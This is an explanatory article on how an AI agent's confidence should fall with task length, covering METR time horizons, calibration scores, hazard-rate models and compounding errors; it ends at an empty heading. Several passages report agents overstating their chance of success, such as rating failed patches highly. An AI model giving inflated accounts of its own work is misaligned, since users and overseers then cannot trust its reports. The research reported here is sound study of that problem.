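# How an AI agent's uncertainty should grow with task length and planning horizon

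## What uncertainty about a long task means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor. At each step, it takes an action, reads the response and chooses the next action. A run is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt, and can last for one step or several hundred. People who hand work to an agent want to know how likely the run is to succeed, and the easiest way to find out is to ask the agent for a percentage. That percentage should depend on how many steps the agent still has to take.

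Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a bug, which would take a skilled programmer ten minutes, and to build a billing system, which would take the same programmer two days. If the agent estimates a 95% chance of fixing the bug, its estimate for the billing system should be lower, because more can go wrong. But it is not obvious whether that estimate should be 85%, 50% or 5%, or how it should change once the work is under way. The same difficulty arises when an agent forecasts an event next year instead of one tomorrow.

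Measured success rates help more with the short request than with the long one. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, keeps an updated page called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives each model a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours, about two working days, were unreliable with the tasks it had. Another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), described capabilities that are also getting harder to measure. An agent given a two-day project therefore has little reliable data on how often models succeed at tasks that long.

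### Steps, working time and waiting time

Researchers use the word "horizon" in more than one sense. It can mean the number of actions the agent still has to take, each of which could be a mistake. It can also mean the time a skilled person would need for the task, which measures the task's difficulty rather than the agent's running time. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A billing-system task that would take a skilled person two days might take an agent three hours and 200 steps.

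A task can also be short in working time but long in steps. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since the problems could be split among many workers. But an agent that must get all thousand right has many steps to complete, and its chance of success may be close to zero.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, found that human completion time predicts an agent's success only imperfectly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. This suggests that the coding agent would be nearly as likely to complete a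 half-hour fix as the ten-minute one, and that its confidence should fall mostly between half an hour and two days.

A forecast's horizon is the calendar time until the question resolves. An agent can estimate next year's economic growth in a single step, but taking more care over that step can't remove the uncertainty, because much of it comes from events that have not happened yet. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2022) studies repeated forecasts of one fixed quantity, growth in German and US output, which become easier as the date approaches.

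### What grows when uncertainty grows

For a yes/no outcome, such as whether the billing system will pass its tests, a longer task means a lower success probability p. How fast p falls depends on how the risk of failure is spread over the task. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures uncertainty by the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p). As p falls, this variance rises from 0.09 at 90% to its maximum of 0.25 at 50%, then shrinks to 0.09 at 10% and about 0.01 at 1%. The right forecast for a very long task can therefore be near-certain failure. If only one in fifty such tasks succeeds, an agent that gives each a 50% chance is badly overconfident, even if its answer looks modest.

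The high end of the success-rate scale matters most to anyone deciding what to delegate. METR (2026) cautions that a 50% time horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task. Where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

If the user asks how long the billing system will take, the answer is a quantity, and growing uncertainty means a wider range. The agent might say 8 to 15 minutes for the fix and 9 to 40 hours for the billing system. A range with a stated probability, say 90%, is a prediction interval, and its coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the true value. How fast the range should widen depends on how shocks accumulate over time. It should narrow as the date gets closer. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision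 Process of Professional Forecasters*, found strong evidence that the variances economic forecasters report shrink in this way.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the total uncertainty of a run as the sum of the uncertainty at every turn. A common measure is entropy, the unpredictability of the next action and the next response. Entropy is never negative for discrete choices like these, so the total never falls as a run gets longer, even if the run is certain to succeed. This total can be confused with uncertainty about the outcome. An agent may be sure that it will find a bug but quite unsure which file it will open next.

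### Confidence in advance, on the way and in a single step

The estimate also depends on when the user asks for it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent, built on the same model as the coding agent, estimate the chance of success before, during and after the run. Before the run it could read only the task and the existing code. During the run it also saw the partial work, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In the paper's opening example, a repair to an authentication service, the patch failed even though the estimates were 72% before the run, 78% during it and 92% after it.

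In-advance confidence is the estimated probability of success before the task starts. Running confidence is the estimated probability of eventual success partway through, given everything that has happened so far. Both differ from step confidence, which is the probability that a single step is correct. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues for eventual success as the target because long tasks allow many valid routes, which leaves the correctness of a single step ill-defined. An agent can also notice a wrong turn and still finish, or make a series of sensible moves and deliver something broken.

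*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sets separate standards for step confidence and running confidence. It requires running confidence to be calibrated at each checkpoint separately, among the runs that reach it. If calibration were averaged across checkpoints, underconfidence early in a run could cancel out overconfidence later.

### How to score the percentages

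To define the usual measures, suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It gives five of them a 90% chance of success, and four succeed. It gives the other five a 50% chance, and one succeeds.

An agent is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that 70% of the things it gives a 70% probability happen. This agent is overconfident at both levels, since its 90% tasks succeed 80% of the time and its 50% tasks succeed 20% of the time. Its mean confidence is 70% and its success rate is 50%, so the signed gap is +20 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and success rate across bins of predictions grouped by stated confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Here the two bins are equally full and have gaps of 0.10 and 0.30, so the ECE is 0.20.

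Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures, regardless of how high confidence is on average. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random success had higher confidence than a random failure, with ties counting half. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The success had higher confidence in 16 pairs, lower in one, and the same in eight, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.80. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

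The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better, and this agent scores 0.21. The table compares that score with the scores for two other ways of answering on the same ten tasks.

| Stated confidence | Mean | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five tasks, 50% for five | 70% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
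| 50% for all ten | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80% for the first five, 20% for the other five | 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

As Lin and colleagues point out, an agent that always states its average success rate is perfectly calibrated. But its estimates don't help a user choose which result to check. On the Brier score, the agent that always says 50% scores worse than even the overconfident agent, which at least gave higher probabilities to the more promising tasks.

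Real agents' success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length, so there is plenty of room to tell likely successes from likely failures. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the 50% time horizon of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of 50% for every task would be about right on average but 50 percentage points off on two-thirds of them.

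Recalibration cannot make an agent better at telling correct work from incorrect work. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex, judging finished patches on 100 coding tasks, gave an average 73% chance of success when 35% were correct, with an AUROC of 0.58. Fitting a smooth curve from stated confidence to observed success cut the ECE to 0.01. Such a curve does not change the order of the estimates, so the AUROC remains 0.58.

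The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. If the real chance is p and the agent states c, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The agent can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when c equals p. Hathidara uses this property to train agents. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If the real chance is 70%, an agent that states 70% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while one that states 100% has an expected error of only 0.30, so the score rewards exaggeration.

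Brier scores are hard to compare across task lengths because the expected score depends on the chance of success. An agent that reports its true odds expects a score of 0.25 on tasks where it has a 50% chance, and about 0.01 on tasks where it has a 1% chance. Lower scores are better, so a better score on the longest tasks may only mean that the agent has almost no chance of completing them.

### Distance still to go and steps already taken

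Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step has an independent 99% chance of being correct, and a single wrong step makes the whole task fail. Before starting, the agent should be 37% confident that it will succeed (0.99^100). Once it knows that the first 50 steps are correct, its confidence should rise to 61% (0.99^50), because only 50 steps remain.

Now suppose the agent has taken 50 of the 100 steps and cannot tell whether they were correct. The chance that they all were is 61%, and the chance that the next 50 will be is also 61%, so the chance that all 100 are correct is still 37%. Completing half the steps doesn't make the agent more confident of success unless it has evidence that the finished work is sound.

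Most evidence falls between those extremes. Suppose the agent runs a test after step 50 that always passes sound work but also passes flawed work one time in five. A pass raises the probability that the first half is sound from 61% to 88%, and the running confidence from 37% to 54%. A fail lowers both to zero.

An agent can also gain information as it works. Oh and colleagues give the example of an agent booking a flight, which starts out unsure of the dates and budget and becomes surer as the user answers its questions. On other tasks, a high step count is itself a sign of likely failure. Hathidara predicted outcomes in three simulated environments from step number and output length alone, without any stated confidence, and got AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86. A confidence measure pooled over all steps can therefore score well because some tasks are easy or some steps come near the end of a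 run, even when the agent cannot tell how its current attempt is going.

### Why a calibrated confidence has no predictable drift

An agent that is at 70% now and expects to be at 60% on average ten steps later already has grounds for saying 60%. The general rule follows from the law of total expectation, by which the average of conditional averages, each weighted by its probability, is the overall average. Write h(t) for the history up to step t and c(t) for the probability of success given that history. Since h(t+1) contains h(t),

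E[c(t+1) | h(t)] = E[P(success | h(t+1)) | h(t)] = P(success | h(t)) = c(t).

Today's estimate equals the expected value of tomorrow's, which makes the sequence of estimates a martingale. The estimate can still jump, but the expected change is zero.

The halfway test follows the rule. The agent passes with probability 68%, which raises confidence to 54%, and fails with probability 32%, which lowers it to zero. The weighted average is 37%. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who wins an election only by avoiding every gaffe until polling day. With three periods left and even odds of a gaffe in each, an observer starts by giving the politician a 1/8 chance of winning. That estimate doubles after each period without a gaffe, to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1, and drops to zero at the first gaffe. The average over all possible histories stays at 1/8. Someone who averaged only the campaigns without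 a gaffe so far would see confidence rise and might mistake the rise for bias.

The rule requires an agent to be calibrated at each checkpoint and to use everything in its history. An agent that knew the outcome at step 10, then forgot it and fell back on its average success rate at step 20, would be calibrated at both points, but its revisions would be predictable. The rule also applies only at moments the agent can recognise when they arrive, such as step 20. An agent often cannot recognise the halfway point of a run, because nobody knows how long the run will be until it ends. If runs stop at the first mistake, every run is still flawless at its halfway point, so even an ideal agent looks overconfident there. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents on long tasks averaged 77% confidence at the halfway point, while 31% of the runs succeeded. The choice of checkpoint may account for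 some of that gap, but it cannot explain why the agents still averaged 65% confidence at the end.

Actual forecasters break the rule often enough that researchers use it as a test of rationality. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a judge model rate how strongly language models held a view at the start and end of their reasoning. Across event forecasting, contested value questions and predictions about paper acceptance, the starting view often predicted the change, and models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) found a related pattern in human forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests, so forecasters who had just cut an estimate tended to cut it again.

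## How the chance of success falls with task length

The martingale rule governs how an agent should revise its confidence during a run, but not what its initial confidence should be. An agent that gives the two-day billing system a 90% chance of success when the real chance is 30% starts the run far too confident. To set its initial confidence correctly, it should account for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

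### When every step carries the same risk

If a task has H steps, each independently correct with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance of success is p^H. The earlier example used H = 100 and p = 0.99. Taking logarithms shows that the chance of success falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. The table gives this number, rounded to the nearest step.

| Step accuracy | 50% success | 80% success | 90% success |
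|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 105 |

When errors are rare, the longest task an agent can complete with a given chance of success is almost inversely proportional to its error rate. Cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% of steps therefore makes that task about ten times longer. Requiring a 90% chance of success instead of 50% divides the maximum length by between six and seven. If the billing system takes 200 steps, an agent can average at most about one error per 1,900 steps to have a 90% chance of finishing it.

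Small errors in estimating step accuracy also compound with length. An agent that gets 99% of steps right succeeds in 13% of 200-step runs, compared with 2% at 98% accuracy and 37% at 99.5%. An agent is unlikely to know its own accuracy to within half a percentage point, particularly when some steps only read a log file and others rewrite a database. The formula also assumes that mistakes are fatal and that accuracy stays constant throughout a run, assumptions that experiments on long runs have tested. The rate at which agents complete whole tasks of different lengths is a safer starting point for estimating the chance of success in advance.

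### How METR measures the 50% time horizon

METR collects such rates for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires skilled professionals, times their attempts at each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task usually gets about four human attempts. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

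METR fits a separate curve to each model's results. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) the formula is equivalent to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. It is easiest to read as odds, since the odds of success are (h/t)^β. If β is 1, every doubling of length halves the odds. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

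The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which Cotra, a member of METR's staff, wrote in March 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
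| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March METR also corrected a fitting mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The most recent figures, from METR's November update, are longer still. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, an agent that based its confidence on the horizon of a model one year older would underestimate the length of task it can finish by a factor of about ten.

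Estimates of longer horizons are less reliable. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the Opus 4.6 estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The choice of tasks matters at shorter lengths too. When METR revised its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one early GPT-4 version fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November suite are estimates.

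### Ord's half-life model

METR chose its curve because it describes the data reasonably well, not because of any theory about how agents fail. Ord proposed such a theory in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using METR's first results, which came from the 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). He supposed that an agent that hasn't failed so far has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. In survival analysis, this chance is called the hazard rate.

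The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length t, as exp(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate. This is p^H again with minutes in place of steps, and the 50% time horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The result is the same whether an hour's task is treated as one piece or as six pieces of ten minutes.

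The model also links the 50% horizon, or half-life, to the horizons at higher success rates. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% of the time on tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. Under this model, an agent with a 12-hour half-life would reach the 98% success rate that METR mentions for critical work only on tasks of up to about 21 minutes.

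Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others. The exponential curves have one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.25. A constant hazard gives 0.32, which Ord considered within the margin of error. METR's curve with β = 1 gives exactly 0.25. Ord did not formally compare the two kinds of curve.

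A constant hazard fit the human results less well. People completed about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would predict a success rate of around 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier failures. Another possible explanation was that the graph pooled people of different ability, which flattens the curve even if each person has a constant hazard.

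### A hazard that falls with length

Early in 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the next simplest in survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ).

Here S(t) is the chance of success at length t, λ sets the scale and κ controls how the hazard changes. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises if κ is above 1, as it does for ageing machinery, and falls if κ is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord reported that every model had a κ significantly below 1 and accepted that agents probably do not have a constant hazard.

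Ord gives κ as about 0.6 for the AI models and 0.37 for people. But the estimates for leading models range from about 0.6 to 0.9, so 0.6 is near the bottom of that range. With κ = 0.6, doubling the length of a task raises the success probability to the power 1.5 instead of squaring it. The table compares the curves for an agent whose 50% horizon is one hour.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
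|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 6% |

So an agent that knows only its half-life and assumes a constant hazard will be too confident about short tasks and not confident enough about long ones. The size of the error depends on κ. At κ = 0.9, the Weibull curve gives an 82% chance of success at 15 minutes and 9% at four hours, close to the constant-hazard figures.

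METR's curve has a falling hazard as well. With β = 1, the hazard at length t is 1/(h + t), which is half as high at the 50% horizon as at the start. METR's curve and the Weibull therefore differ mainly for very short and very long tasks. The longest task the agent in the table could do with 99% success would take a person 36 seconds on METR's curve and about 3 seconds on the Weibull. For the curves fitted to real models, Ord puts the Weibull figure at a twentieth of METR's.

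The results so far don't show which curve is right. Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better, but he leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. METR compared several curves by holding out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, with the Weibull and several others close behind. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curves later beat that shared-slope curve on all 12 of their measures of predictive accuracy. Most of the gain was on models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes; for the strongest models, their curves nearly matched the logistic one. All of these curves predict much the same chance of success on tasks near an agent's 50% horizon, but they differ on how short a task must be for the agent to succeed 99% of the time.

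### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The hazard can fall even if agents do not become more reliable as they work. Ord had pointed out in a footnote to the 2025 paper that some tasks may be harder than others per minute of human time, and that averaging over them would make the hazard fall.

Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of hard tasks, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and easy tasks, with a half-life of 8 hours, and the hazard is constant within each group. Among 30-minute tasks, the agent completes 50% of the hard ones and 96% of the easy ones, or 73% overall. Among four-hour tasks, it completes 0.4% of the hard ones and 71% of the easy ones, or 36% overall. Someone who saw the 73% and assumed a single constant hazard would expect only 8% at four hours, because four hours is eight half-hours and 0.73^8 is 0.08.

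The constant-rate forecast goes wrong because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes as task length grows, from about a third at 30 minutes to fewer than one in 150 at four hours. Beyond four hours, nearly every success is on an easy task, so the overall chance of success falls almost as slowly as it does for easy tasks alone. The overall hazard drops from 0.74 per hour for the shortest tasks to 0.09 per hour at four hours, although no individual task's hazard has changed.

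The overall hazard falls with task length whenever λ differs between tasks. The overall success rate is the average of exp(−λt), and its hazard at length t is the mean of λ among the tasks that still succeed at that length. The slope of this hazard is minus the variance of λ among the same tasks, so the slope is negative unless they all have the same λ. For example, if λ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success rate is h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with β = 1.

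On many tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, which is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ this much. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. If success depended only on length and each attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

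So many unanimous results suggest that tasks differ even more than in the example with two half-lives. An agent with a 71% chance of success on every attempt would get the same result eight times in a row only 6% of the time. Many tasks are probably either near-certain successes or near-certain failures for a given model, perhaps because some long tasks include something the model cannot do. Retrying the near-certain failures would help very little.

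The same averaging applies when an agent is unsure of its own reliability, and the two half-lives are equally likely guesses about one task instead of the half-lives of different tasks in a test suite. An agent might think its step accuracy is equally likely to be 98.5% or 99.5%. If it used the average, 99%, it would estimate a 37% chance of success over 100 steps and a 1.8% chance over 400. Averaging the two success rates instead gives 41% and 6.9%. The longer the task, the more the estimate depends on the possibility that the agent's accuracy is the higher of the two.

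An agent unsure of its own failure rate should therefore let its confidence fall more slowly than exponentially as tasks get longer. This slower decline does not justify high confidence, since an agent with a 6.9% chance of success will still probably fail. If the task description shows whether the four-hour job is easy or hard, the agent should forecast 71% for an easy job and 0.4% for a hard one. It should use the 36% average only if it cannot tell.

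### How far to trust human time

The human working time behind all these curves is hard to measure, as well as being an imperfect guide to difficulty. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Errors in timing have the same effect as differences in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard and a half-life of one hour, and its task is labeled as four hours but is equally likely to need 80 minutes or 12 hours. Its chance of success is 20%, compared with 6% if the task were certain to need four hours.

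Some of the fall in the hazard may therefore come from errors in the recorded task lengths. This hardly matters for an agent judging its chances in advance, because the agent must also guess how long a new task would take a person, and the flatter curve already allows for bad guesses. It matters more for anyone using κ to learn how agents fail.

Occasional failures on trivial tasks distort the curve in a similar way. METR changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted its curve. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. A few surprising failures on easy tasks had flattened the whole curve, so it fell more slowly on long tasks too. METR also tried capping the chance of success at 99.5%, reasoning that even people fail trivial tasks once in 100 or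 200 attempts. An agent should probably also allow for a small chance of failure on short tasks, where a logistic curve predicts almost none.

Systematic errors in the human times could be larger than any of this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that an error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR leaves failed human attempts out of a task's length, and counting them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version. So the trend across models is more certain than any one model's horizon, which is what an agent needs to set its confidence.

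The curve is supported by the least data for the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite take eight hours or more, people had been timed on just five of those, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to stay linear beyond that. It could flatten somewhere between a day and a month, as they found it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or become unusually steep. For a two-week project, this uncertainty may matter more than the choice between a Weibull and a logistic curve.

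A curve from one kind of work also doesn't carry over to another. METR finds similar growth in other fields but very different horizons, and its agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying only on automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 for Google. The chart-based horizons were extrapolated from a broader index of AI capability, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, an agent doing ordinary company work would be unwise to assume that the headline horizon applies to it.

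The shape of the curve affects how an agent should use a figure like OpenAI's 16 minutes. An 80% success rate at 16 minutes implies a 50% rate at about 50 minutes if the hazard is constant, but at about 105 minutes if κ = 0.6.

### Across tasks and within a run

Ord's title refers to hazards that decline "as a task goes on", but the fits use only the length of each task and whether the agent passed, not when a failing run went wrong. Reading the curve as a description of a single run therefore requires assuming that the first half-hour of a four-hour task is as risky as a whole half-hour task.

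Under that assumption, the agent with the two half-lives starts a four-hour task with 36% confidence. If it learns after 30 minutes that all its work so far is sound, its confidence should rise to 49%, which is 36% divided by the 73% chance of getting that far. Suppose instead that the agent can do every part of 36% of four-hour tasks and everything but the final piece of the rest. Its success rate at four hours is still 36%, so it should start with the same confidence. But its confidence should then stay at 36% until it reaches the final piece, because it would have done the earlier work correctly on either kind of task.

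## Why errors build up over many steps, and when they do not

The formula p^H assumes that every step is equally reliable, whatever came before it. Success rates on whole tasks cannot test this assumption, so researchers have designed tasks in which they can score each step.

The formula holds on some of these tasks. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) looked at long additions containing exactly 15 carries of a kind that models often get wrong. Some models' mistakes looked independent, so the chance of a correct sum was the chance of getting one carry right, raised to the power of 15. In most agents' work, though, each step starts from the results of the previous steps.

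### When one mistake leads to more

Researchers studied this problem in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's actions, well before language-model agents existed. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell analysed a learner that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations an expert meets. A single mistake can put the learner in a situation the expert never met. For example, a self-driving car trained only on good driving may drift onto the verge, fail to return to the road, and then act wrongly at every remaining step. Over T steps, the chance of such a mistake and the number of steps it can affect both grow with T. If each wrong step adds a penalty of at most 1, the learner's expected total penalty can therefore exceed the expert's by up to εT².

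Suppose the agent building the billing system makes a mistake at 1% of steps. If its mistakes are independent, it should expect 0.2 wrong steps in 20 and 2 in 200. If the first mistake spoils every later step, it should expect 2 wrong steps in 20 and 114 in 200. But the chance of a flawless 200-step run is 13% either way. So if one mistake is enough to fail the task, the agent needs to know only its error rate before the first mistake, and not how a mistake affects later steps.

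Compounding errors may also explain less in robotics than this theory suggests. Robots trained by imitation often carry out a long series of actions before looking at the scene again, and one explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested this on a simulated furniture task. More training data and human corrections could raise the success rate, but they barely changed the length of series that worked best. Giving the robot a longer memory of what it had seen changed that length more.

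### An experiment that isolates execution

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests how reliably language models carry out instructions, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Because the dictionary supplies the knowledge and the words supply the plan, any failure is one of execution. The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 samples, and told them to answer without reasoning first.

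All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total correct for 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%. Accuracy also fell over the run when the researchers scored each turn separately, counting an addition as correct even if it started from a wrong total. An agent that estimated its accuracy per step from its first few steps would be too confident about the rest of the run.

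Accuracy could fall because the conversation is getting longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. After an error-free history, models were less accurate than on turn 1, so length alone lowered accuracy. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate they were, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Errors may lead to more errors because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is likely.

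Earlier mistakes did not make Qwen3's thinking models less accurate. These models learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Ordinary models prompted to reason step by step still got worse after earlier mistakes. The reinforcement learning may teach a model to pursue the right answer instead of continuing a pattern. Old mistakes may also have had less influence because the setup deleted the thinking models' earlier reasoning. Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped ordinary models, but this works only on tasks where the older turns no longer matter.

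Reasoning also let models handle much longer lists at once. In a second test, the researchers gave each model many words together and looked for the longest list it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table shows the per-step error rate that would produce 80% accuracy at that length if every step were equally reliable.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
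|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 steps | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 steps | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 steps | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 steps | 1 in 540 |

Without reasoning, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 could complete more than six steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, completed over 100. Error rates of 1 in 540 and 1 in 9,800 would be hard to tell apart in a short test, but over 2,000 steps the first gives a 2% chance of success and the second 82%.

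### How earlier errors do their damage

The running total is much simpler than an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that errors resembling self-conditioning accounted for about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of general research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. These figures are rough because whether a step is wrong is often a matter of opinion.

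*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) later found a similar pattern, with an error rate of 3.1% after a correct reasoning step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Part of this gap could arise because harder problems produce more errors throughout, even if one error does not cause the next. The experiment with planted errors avoids this ambiguity because the researchers chose the errors themselves.

In software work, a mistake also stays in the code. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in one codebase. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they built on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same systems could fix from correct code. An agent that multiplied its success rates on separate bugs to predict its success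 on the whole series would be overconfident.

Peng and colleagues recommend using that product as a baseline. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time from a clean start, it should complete all four 41% of the time. If it actually does so 10% of the time, something about doing them in one long run is making the later repairs harder. The cause could be broken code, a confusing history or a forgotten goal, and finding out which requires further experiments.

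In calculations where each step uses earlier results, one mistake can cause most of the errors. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) analyzed a 64-step run with 45 wrong steps. In 19 of them the model lacked a value it needed, and the other 26 were wrong only because they used an earlier wrong result. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model work through MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's fingerprint, in 196 dependent tool calls. Each failed run had a single original error that spread. One of these errors, a jump from step 40 to step 48, kept recurring. Mistakes that recur aren't random, so an agent can't assume that a second attempt would be independent of the first.

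### Steps that become less reliable, and sudden limits

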